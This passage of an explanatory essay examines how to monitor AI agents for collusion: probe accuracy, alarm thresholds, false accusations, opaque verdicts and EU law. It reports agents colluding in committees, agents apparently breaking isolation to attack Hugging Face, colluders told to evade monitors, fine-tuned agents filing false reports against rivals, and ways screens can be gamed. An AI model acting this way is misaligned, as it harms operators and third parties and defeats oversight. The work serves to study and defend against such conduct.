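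Rose and colleagues ran this 48 times for 10 rounds each and counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of the 480 rounds. They then applied the probe they had trained on Qwen3-32B's instructed committees, without retraining it. This probe had ranked the covert blackjack games almost perfectly. Here, the method that uses sorted activations had an AUROC of 0.73, and the method that uses the similarity of activations had 0.64. The three methods that use only the probe's scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

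The probe may have struggled partly because these groups were smaller than the groups of four it was trained on. The labels are also uncertain. A language-model judge found collusion stated in the agents' explanations of their verdicts or their later reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues can't tell whether the other agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. An agent that accepts work it hasn't been able to check may be returning a favour, or it may be careless. If many were careless, even a perfect collusion detector would score badly on these labels.

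Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on collusion episodes that Shi and colleagues released. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, reached 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman explain that the agents in these episodes discuss the collusion openly in their channel.

This seems to contradict the finding that only 2 of 229 rounds stated it, but Rose and colleagues generated new episodes with a model they chose themselves. Their judge also read the explanations and reflections, while Mohsin and Rahman refer to the messages in the channel. Running both detectors on the same episodes, text and labels would show whether the agents or the evaluation caused the difference.

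The tests with decliners may help explain the probe's failure. They suggested that such probes mainly detect a collusive instruction or an active collusive goal, and two agents that approve each other's work to finish sooner may have neither. A word counter doesn't depend on such a goal, but it would be useless against pricing programs that never write anything. Good performance on instructed collusion is therefore not enough reason to choose a monitor for uninstructed collusion. The evidence covers too few environments to show which monitor would be a good default.

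### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

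OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, helps establish how people noticed the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after that disclosure and a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers and then moved to contain them.

Unlike the pricing programs, these agents left plenty of text, but a transcript monitor could have used it only if someone had known about the board and connected the monitor to it. For this kind of coordination, an alarm for any unexpected connection between isolated agents might have been more useful than a better monitor of the approved channels. However, the alarm would not have distinguished the attackers from the other agents on the board. If all 1,200 agents there had triggered it, only about 58% would have been attackers.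 The rest had broken their isolation without joining the attack, which is a different offence that an operator would also want to know about.

The incident also complicates the definition of collusion. Rose and colleagues point out that no agent was left worse off, and that it isn't obvious any agent benefited, except in terms of the goals OpenAI had set for the test. They therefore define harmful actions by what the operator or an outside party considers harmful, without assuming that agents have interests of their own. By that standard, the damage to Hugging Face is enough for the agents' actions to count as harmful.

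Rose and colleagues tried to reproduce one part of this behaviour on a small scale. They tested whether four agents working at the same time would post a solution if they found a note on a shared board asking for help. In 1,152 runs with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, at least two agents read the note in 153, and only four agents posted a solution.

On this data, the five probe methods had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74. With so few positive cases, even the highest value is weak evidence. If the four agents were in four separate runs and the other 149 runs were honest, a random detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 0.74 is only about 1.6 standard deviations above chance.

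The probe also came from a different model, Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 activations per layer where GPT-OSS-120B has 2,880. Rose and colleagues cut the longer lists to fit, but there is no reason to expect the activation in a given position to mean the same thing in both models. They call the results exploratory. It would be better to train the probe on the model it monitors and test it on many more cases of agents sharing solutions, though these are hard to collect when only four agents in 1,152 runs do so.

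## Setting the alarm threshold and estimating false accusations

A score becomes an alarm only when somebody chooses a threshold. The usual way is to score a set of cases known to be honest and put the threshold near the top of their scores. Mohsin and Rahman use a rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that gives statistical guarantees for any scoring system. For *m* honest cases and a false-alarm budget α, the rule is

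threshold = the honest score at position (1 − α) × (*m* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest

Suppose the school district has scored 999 committee meetings known to be honest and will accept a false alarm rate of 1%. The threshold is the 990th smallest score, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, and nine of the honest meetings score higher. If the next honest meeting resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking. It raises a false alarm only if it falls in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

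This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simple screen. But it fails if new honest meetings differ from the old ones, for example because the committees start to buy software as well as laptops.

The 1% is also an average over all the sets of honest meetings the district might have collected. With 999 meetings, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, the district should use the 995th smallest score instead.

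This stronger guarantee requires a minimum number of honest cases, which Gao (2026) gives as 59 for a 5% budget in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If the set contains none of the highest-scoring 5% of honest cases, even its highest score is too low a threshold. A set of *n* cases misses them all with probability 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. By the same formula, a 1% budget requires 299 cases and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 honest cases for calibration, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, not a perfect false-alarm rate.

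### How many flags would be correct

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong if collusion is rare. Nobody knows how common collusion is among deployed agents, but suppose a monitor checks 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are collusive. With a recall of 86%, it flags 86 of the collusive episodes. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. Only 86 of its 1,085 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

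In general, if *p* is the share of episodes that are collusive,

share of correct flags = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

The table applies this formula to the two probes that Mohsin and Rahman trained. The first probe mostly detects that an agent was told to collude.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Recall | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 episodes is collusive | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is collusive |
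|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-negative probe | 1% | 86% | 8% | 46% |
| Decision probe | 1% | 45% | 4% | 31% |
| Hard-negative probe | 0.1% | 70% | 41% | 88% |
| Decision probe | 0.1% | 24% | 19% | 71% |

Prevalence matters as much as detector quality. If collusion were ten times rarer than in the first scenario, fewer than 1% of the flags in the top row would be correct.

A flag multiplies the odds of collusion by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 86 in the top row. That is strong evidence, but when the odds start at 1 to 999, most flags are still false. Even a monitor with perfect recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

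A stricter threshold raises the share of correct flags, but with diminishing returns because recall falls too. The decision probe loses almost half of its recall when the false-alarm budget drops from 1% to 0.1%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds that in surveillance generally, the share of correct flags may level off as the criterion becomes stricter. The results at 0.1% are also uncertain because they depend on only about four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.26%, so the 19% in the table could be anywhere from 8% to 46%.

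False accusations can also outnumber correct ones when people read the transcripts and sabotage is rare. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports how human auditors judged 55 sabotaged and 49 benign research assignments. At a confidence threshold of 50%, they flagged 30 of the sabotaged assignments and 17 of the benign ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only 1.6% of such flags would be correct. At a threshold of 90%, the auditors flagged two sabotaged assignments and no benign ones, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of zero. With 49 benign cases, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, in which case fewer than 1% of flags would be correct at the same prevalence.

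The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of honest episodes. At the 1% threshold, the hard-negative probe raises 19 false alarms in Mohsin and Rahman's 1,900 honest episodes, and roughly 15 of them come from the 300 episodes where an agent declines to collude. The other 1,600 episodes produce about four, a rate of 0.25%. In a system where nobody tries to recruit honest agents, about a quarter of the flags in the top row would be correct, instead of 8%. If outsiders often sent instructions to collude and the agents refused them, the share would be lower than 8%.

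The prevalence of collusion is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. In the example, the monitor raises 1,085 alarms, compared with about 1,000 if nobody colluded. An operator would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely to attribute the extra 85 to collusion. A threshold based on 999 honest cases could have a false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%, which would produce about 500 to 1,700 alarms without any collusion.

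### Checking after every round

A live monitor scores a group repeatedly, so false alarms add up, as in the earlier example of 20 checks on the laptop committee.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on agents while another agent pressed them for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. The probe scored every call to the model before the model wrote its output. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But the test episodes had about 20 scored calls each, so Raghav concludes that halting an agent at any alarm would stop most benign episodes.

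Only 38 of the 1,825 scored calls leaked the secret, although 43% of the episodes contained a leak. The probe caught about 31 of the 38. If it also flagged 5% of the calls without a leak, that would add 89 false alarms, and only about one flag in four would be correct.

One solution is to calibrate on whole meetings. The district takes the highest score from any round of each honest meeting and applies the threshold rule to those 999 scores. A new honest meeting then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, however many times the monitor checks it. But the new meetings must have roughly the same number of rounds as the old ones, because a longer meeting has more chances to reach a high score.

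Sequential testing offers another solution, which works even when nobody knows how long the meeting will last. Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that updates an evidence ratio after every round:

evidence ratio = P(all scores so far, if some agents collude) / P(all scores so far, if nobody colludes)

The ratio starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a budget of 1%. By Ville's inequality, an honest meeting then has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm.

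To see why, imagine 1,000 honest meetings, each with a gambler who starts with $1 and makes a fair bet in every round, so that the gambler's money always equals the meeting's evidence ratio. Fair bets don't change the gamblers' average total, which stays at $1,000 after any number of rounds. If each gambler stops on reaching $100, then on average no more than ten can get there, because ten would already hold $1,000.

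In a made-up example, the highest score is "high" in 10% of honest rounds and 60% of collusive ones, and the rounds are independent. A high round multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A low round multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. In honest rounds, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (0.4/0.9), or 1, so the bet is fair.

| Round | Highest score | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
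| 1 | high | 6 |
| 2 | high | 36 |
| 3 | low | 16 |
| 4 | high | 96 |

The ratio stays just below 100, so there is no alarm. One more high round would raise it to 576. A test that waited until the end of round 4 and flagged any meeting with at least three high rounds would have caught this one, and its false-alarm rate is only 0.4%. Over four rounds, that test catches 48% of collusive meetings, while the sequential alarm catches 22%. But the sequential alarm can go off after three rounds, and it remains valid if the meeting continues.

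The guarantee also depends on knowing how honest agents score. If 15% of honest rounds scored high instead of 10%, the bets would no longer be fair, and the limit on the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 4%.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *E-valuator* when they estimated the ratios from data. Their monitor was meant to stop agents that were heading for a wrong answer, so a false alarm meant stopping an agent that would have succeeded. With a false-alarm budget of 40%, a variant of the 1/α rule had a rate of 41% on one set of questions. They solved this by calibrating the threshold on the highest estimated ratio in each successful run. At the same budget, this version had a false-alarm rate of 31% and a recall of 78%. A 40% budget may be reasonable for saving computing time, but it would be far too loose for accusing agents of collusion.

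### Thresholds that stop working

Mohsin and Rahman tested monitors on new tasks without changing their thresholds. They moved one probe from committees to code review and another from code review to committees. Both still ranked the episodes well, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966. But the thresholds, which were set for a 1% false-alarm rate, produced rates of 2.5% and 4.0%. At 4.0%, the 100,000 episodes in the earlier example would produce almost 4,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of flags would be correct even if recall stayed at 86%.

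The threshold did much worse in the test with a goal trained into the model's weights, where the hard-negative probe flagged 21% of runs in one control set and 28% in the other. The 28% came from the original model, which had no extra training, so something about the new setting other than the training must have raised the scores. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 21% would mean that only about 1 flag in 200 was correct, even with perfect recall.

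Smaller changes also affect the scores. Honest agents with a private briefing scored higher than expected when the briefing used a wording that was not in the probe's training data. Mohsin and Rahman corrected for this by calibrating on a wording held out of training. They had promised false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, and the rates after this correction were 1.0% and 5.6%.

Gao found a similar problem in a test where agents read malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced actual rates of 18.7% for a probe and 20.0% for a monitor that also used the text. Gao calculated that the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms if the new honest cases had resembled the old ones.

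An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between types of honest work. With a 5% budget, Gao's text-based monitor flagged only 2 of 75 honest cases, but both were among the 14 that involved the messaging program Slack. Two false alarms are too few to show a pattern, but an operator should check whether one type of honest work gets most of the false alarms.

Scores can also drift downwards, so that the monitor misses more collusion. Mohsin and Rahman told their agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states. With the threshold unchanged, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared, so an operator who tracked only those might have thought the monitor had improved. Most of the loss in recall came from a general drop in scores, and a lower threshold recovered much of it.

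### Recalibrating on traffic that may include collusion

Mohsin and Rahman recommend keeping the probe and resetting its threshold on honest traffic from the new task, which doesn't require any examples of collusion. The district could run the monitor silently during 999 of its own meetings and use the 990th smallest score as the new threshold.

However, the district can't be sure that all of those meetings were honest. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studied this problem for anomaly detectors in general. It found that undetected bad cases usually make the threshold too high, so false alarms stay within the limit but recall falls.

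The loss of recall can be large even for a perfect detector, one that scores every collusive meeting above every honest one. Suppose 20 of the 999 meetings were collusive without the district's knowledge. The threshold is still the tenth-highest score, which now belongs to a collusive meeting, and a new collusive meeting has to score higher to raise an alarm. The new meeting is equally likely to take any of the 21 places among the collusive meetings, and only the top ten places raise an alarm, so recall is 10/21.

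| Collusive meetings among the 999 | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% |

The monitor would therefore miss the most where collusion was already common, and the lack of false alarms would make it look reliable.

If all 999 meetings were honest, deleting the 20 highest scores before setting the threshold would raise the district's false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.9%, because the new threshold would be the 29th-highest of the original scores. Bashari and colleagues recommend investigating a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and removing only those that turn out to be bad. In their experiments, this improved recall without the rise in false alarms that came from deleting the top scores unchecked.

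It may work less well for collusion. An investigator who can't see a private deal may, like a human labeller, mistake the meeting for an honest one and leave its high score in the calibration set.

The district could instead stage its own meetings with agents that have no private channel and no contact with suppliers. It would then have good reason to believe that nobody colluded, but real meetings could score higher for innocent reasons. For example, two honest agents that privately divided up the reading might trigger an alarm because no staged meeting included a private conversation.

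## Acting on a verdict that cannot be explained

When the monitor flags agents 2 and 4 on the laptop committee, the school district can read their messages, close their private channel, remove them from the committee, or seek a penalty against the people who operate them. These responses need different amounts of evidence because, if the flag is wrong, reading the messages does little harm but a penalty could ruin an honest business.

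Suppose undetected collusion would cost the district $15,000, and removing an honest agent costs $3,000 in delays and lost business for its operator. If *p* is the probability that a flagged agent is colluding, removal is worthwhile on average when

*p* × 15,000 > (1 − *p*) × 3,000

which means that *p* must be above 1/6, or 17%. Reading the log costs perhaps $50 whether or not anyone colluded, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 50/15,000, or 0.3%. For a fine, the district might consider one wrongful penalty as bad as ten guilty operators going free, and *p* would then have to be above 10/11, or 91%. In the earlier scenario where one episode in 1,000 was collusive, about 8% of flags were correct. That is enough to justify reading the log, but not removing an agent.

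This calculation leaves out how the district arrived at *p*. Even if 95% of a detector's flags were correct, many people would object to a fine based only on its score.

### The case against opaque verdicts

The objection partly assumes that people should be able to answer an accusation. If a written rule flags two agents because they voted together in 19 of the last 20 meetings and a supplier contacted both, their operators can check the minutes or show that the supplier only sent a delivery notice. If a probe gives agent 4 a score of 2.1, the agent's operator has nothing specific to dispute.

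A second premise is that a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether the detector responded to collusion or to something that often accompanies it. The probes that mostly detected the instruction to collude also gave high scores to agents that had refused it. A reviewer who trusted those scores would punish some agents for being offered a bribe they turned down.

The third premise is that a detector repeats its errors. Suppose five people independently review a case, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly finding collusion. A majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But running the same detector five times on the same log is no better than running it once. An appeal to a second office that uses this detector will fail for the same reason as the original defence. If 500 districts buy the detector, an honest habit that triggers it will be flagged as collusion in all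 of them.

Together these premises support the limited conclusion that nobody should lose money or a livelihood because of a score alone. They don't show that opaque detectors are useless, and they apply less strongly to the software than to its owner. A district can stop using its own agents for any reason, as it can with a spreadsheet it no longer trusts.

### Are people any more transparent?

One objection to demanding reasons for a model's verdict is that it sets a double standard, since nobody can fully trace how a human investigator reaches a judgement either. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) attributes this objection to Zerilli and colleagues, and answers that opacity can threaten the autonomy of the people affected whether a machine or a human makes the decision. If so, the demand for reasons applies to both.

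Another difference, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), is that institutions have spent a long time developing checks on human decisions, such as written criteria, bias training, and panels instead of single judges, while comparable checks on algorithms are still new. People may also fail to contest an algorithm's decision because it doesn't occur to them that it could be wrong.

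Another reply is that secrecy prevents gaming. If the district publishes its rule about 19 votes out of 20, two colluders can vote differently at every tenth meeting. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that gaming can be a real problem but argue that it justifies much less secrecy than organisations claim. An organisation that runs a bad detector also benefits from secrecy, so its warnings about gaming may be self-serving.

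They propose starting with information that is of little use for gaming the system, such as error rates and how the errors are distributed across groups. If the errors were lopsided, the organisation would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. For example, the district might publish that its monitor flags 1% of honest meetings overall but 6% of those where members talk in private. Colluders could learn from this to avoid private channels, though they could probably guess that anyway. An honest operator would benefit much more, by learning that a flag on its agents might be due to an innocent private conversation.

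Opacity also does little to prevent gaming. Road builders who raise every bid by the same percentage would evade the neural networks as easily as they would the published screens.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The most serious objection to giving up opaque detectors is that they may be more accurate, in which case giving them up would lead to more false accusations and more undetected collusion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes this, arguing that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and then correcting the data helped much more than changing the algorithm.

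Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant could check the form for the three-rule model in a minute.

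Rudin also objects to explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and nobody knows which ones. Even if the two models always gave the same verdict, they might use different features. For example, the rule "flag members who talk in private" might reproduce nearly all of a probe's flags even though the probe computes something else.

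Rudin's argument applies better to collusion detectors that use bids than to some others, because bids are structured data that economists have already turned into meaningful screens. A short list of rules is therefore worth testing seriously before anyone adopts a neural network. The graph network beat a combination of screens in unfamiliar markets, but that combination was itself an ensemble of machine-learning methods, so we can't tell from the comparison how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

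Messages and activations are harder to interpret. Anyone can print the weights of an activation probe, but nobody knows what most of the activations mean, so the probe is still opaque. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define in fields like image recognition, where deep learning has large advantages, but she thinks some interpretability is possible there too.

Critics also question whether we need to know how a detector works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because it had a good record. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses this kind of view, called reliabilism, as one of three responses to opacity in medicine. The other two are explaining opaque models and building interpretable ones. Grote thinks opacity matters to the extent that it keeps a model from generalising or doctors from making good decisions with it.

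The comparison with aspirin supports collusion detectors less than it seems to. Drug trials can follow thousands of patients and record what happens to them, whereas collusion detectors have mostly been tested on cartels that were caught or on agents that researchers told to collude. Their error rates can also change in a new market or task. A reliabilist would have to wait for a better record before basing serious penalties on a detector's verdict.

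### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Many developers hope to keep the opaque model and produce an explanation for each verdict. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this can work when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own system, but that it fails when the two sides have opposing interests. A bank, for example, gains from giving a rejected borrower an explanation that is hard to challenge.

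The bank can influence the explanation without lying, by choosing the method that produces it. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard explanation methods to one prediction about one person's income, estimating how much each of 12 features had contributed. One method gave the first feature a large share, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. For a complicated model, there is no unique correct way to divide up the credit. If the district's monitor flagged agent 4, the district could choose a method that attributed the flag to private messages over one that attributed it to the agent's position in the speaking order.

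Language-model judges can explain their own verdicts in words, and such explanations contain some real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is

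gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% to 86% correct, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones.

But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. At the same rate, a monitoring system that raised 1,000 flags would give the reviewer 50 to 150 highly misleading explanations. The questions were about health, business and ethics, so the rate for collusion could be quite different.

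An operator could use the same idea to test an explanation. If the judge's stated reason for flagging agent 4 is that it hid a supplier's message, the operator can edit the log so that agent 4 discloses the message, then run the judge again. If the verdict doesn't change, the operator has reason to doubt the explanation.

Researchers haven't settled how to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that criteria can rank the same explanations differently. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even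 accurate predictions and a faithful explanation don't establish that a scientific model works the way the phenomenon does. Similarly, if an explanation correctly reported that a probe responds to private agreement, somebody would still have to find out whether the agreement was collusive.

### How competition authorities use a flag

Competition authorities have used statistical screens for years, and they mostly avoid the problem by not treating the result as a verdict. *Data screening tools in competition investigations*, a note for the OECD by Pachnou and Westrik (2022), says that screens are rarely sufficient proof. Authorities more often use them to decide whether to open an investigation and which cases to take first. They can also use screens to check a complaint or a whistle-blower's report, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations*.

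The law is another reason for caution. Proof of an illegal agreement traditionally requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms Collusion Issues* (2017) explains, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law. A screen can't distinguish tacit collusion from an illegal agreement, a weakness that the OECD (2013) lists along with false positives and false negatives. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves an agreement only if there is no other plausible explanation.

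Screens can still lead to a serious intrusion such as a dawn raid, an unannounced search of company premises. Imhof and colleagues explain that authorities need targeted suspicion against identifiable firms to justify one. They argue that flags on individual tenders can help establish that suspicion, while tests of a whole market rarely meet the standard for opening a formal investigation. If the raid turns up emails that fix prices, the firm has to respond to that evidence, and it matters much less that a neural network picked the tender.

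For language-model agents, the equivalent of a dawn raid is easy if the operator kept the private messages and prompts. For pricing programs that never exchange messages, there may be nothing to seize. An investigator would then need an experiment, such as forcing a price cut, and in many places the law doesn't forbid the behavior that the experiment would reveal.

### Two benefit scandals

A flag that only starts an investigation can still do great harm if the investigation is unfair. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, and that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant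 was a Dutch citizen. The authority could stop a family's payments while it investigated.

Human reviewers were formally part of the process, but they couldn't tell whether a score reflected a missing document or a foreign passport. Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the wider scandal, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. The authority selected many families through investigations of childminding agencies, and an explicit rule, based on a harsh reading of the law, made parents repay a whole year's benefits over small mistakes.

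Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people using simple arithmetic. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns them $1,000 for each fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the formula produces a false debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850.

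Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt shows that a readable rule isn't necessarily safe. Its error survived for years because officials ignored the objections. But once people knew the formula, a critic could demonstrate the error with one payslip, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Dutch parents couldn't have demonstrated an error in a risk score they had never seen. In both countries the accused had to prove their innocence, and many lost money before anyone had properly examined their case.

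### Agents that can get each other banned

A group of AI agents can have the same problems without any officials. In the simulations of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents market products on social media, answer chatbot users' requests, or fish in a shared lake, for up to 15 rounds. The agents that report each other are also competitors, and a banned agent receives no rewards for the rest of the game.

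Half of the agents in each group are bad actors. Some are models fine-tuned on data unrelated to the games, namely bad advice and insecure code. Others have prompts that range from "win at all costs" to explicit instructions to misuse the reports.

The simplest system bans any agent that somebody reports. The fine-tuned bad agents exploited this without being trained to, filing false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot games. In those games, good agents were banned almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same models reported mostly real violations, probably because a rival's overfishing also reduces their own catch.

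The researchers then tried four systems in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, judges reports. "Checked" bans the accused only if the judge finds a clear violation. "Backfire" also bans the reporter if the judge rejects the report. "RepVote" gives every agent a reputation, and the judge looks at a case only when the reputations of those who reported the agent add up to at least 2/3. "EscRepVote" makes each further false report more costly:

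reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*))

Here *n* is the number of false reports and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With *k* set to 3, an agent with four valid and four false reports falls to 6/37 (0.16). RepVote counts each false report only once, so the same agent would have a reputation of 6/11 (0.55) and could keep mixing true and false accusations.

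The scores in the table measure how well each system targets its bans. A score of 1 means the system bans violators and innocent agents at the same rate, as a random system would. If the ratio stayed constant throughout the game, a score of 2 would mean a violator was twice as likely to be banned as an innocent agent.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
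| Ban on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The middle three columns show the results with fine-tuned bad agents, and the last also includes prompted ones. EscRepVote was the most consistent, finishing first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to abuse the reports, because those agents soon got themselves banned. It did worse than random in the chatbot game with fine-tuned agents, partly because good agents that made an honest mistake also lost their places.

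Even the best of these results would be poor by a court's standards. In a group with equal numbers of violators and innocent agents, a constant ratio of 2.39 would mean that 29% of the banned agents were innocent. The true share might be a little lower, since the model that labeled the violators tended to miss violations that a stronger judge found. The two agreed on 81–89% of the agents.

The accused cannot reply or appeal. None of the rules bans collusion. If an honest agent on the laptop committee reported two others for trading votes, the judge, which examines one agent at a time, would probably reject the report. Under EscRepVote, that one rejection would halve the reporter's reputation to 1/3, and its next report would not be enough on its own to trigger a review by the judge.

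### When honest agents stop cooperating

Harsh responses to flags can also discourage coordination that the district wants. Suppose two honest members save $20 of work per meeting by privately dividing up the reading, but this raises their chance of a false alarm by one percentage point. If an alarm leads to removal at a cost of $3,000, the private conversation costs an expected $30, and a sensible operator will tell its agents to stop. If an alarm leads only to a $50 review, the expected cost is 50 cents, and the agents can carry on.

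The same would happen without any instruction if developers trained agents to avoid alarms. The agents could learn to avoid whatever looks like coordination, and the district's five members would then each read every bid alone. Colluders would also adapt, and detectors generally lose recall once agents know they are watched. A severe policy could therefore drive out honest cooperation and make the remaining collusion harder to find.

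### Explanation and appeal in EU law

European law gives explanation rights to some of the people a flag might affect, but no single rule covers all of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people. Under Article 22, they can generally demand human intervention, give their view and contest a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects and is based solely on automated processing of their data. Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, but the Court of Justice has since strengthened the position of people who face automated decisions.

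In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An operator therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every flag. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people can ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy may have to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

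Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of those decisions' main elements. It covers most high-risk uses on the Act's list, in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. A monitor for purchasing agents doesn't obviously belong to any of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July have moved the first high-risk duties to December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so its practical force before then is uncertain.

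Software agents have no rights under these laws, and a company can't use the GDPR to find out why a detector flagged its agent. But if the European Commission accuses the company of running a cartel, Regulation 1/2003 puts the burden of proof on the Commission and entitles the company to see the file and reply. The EU's courts can cancel or reduce any fine. If an online marketplace suspends a seller's account for breaking its terms, the Digital Services Act generally requires a statement of reasons, and larger platforms can't leave the appeal entirely to automated systems.

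### Matching the response to the evidence

These laws leave large gaps, especially for bans on other people's agents in private systems. The district could fill them with its own procedure, which would require more evidence for more serious consequences.

| Response | Evidence required | Protection for the accused |
|---|---|---|
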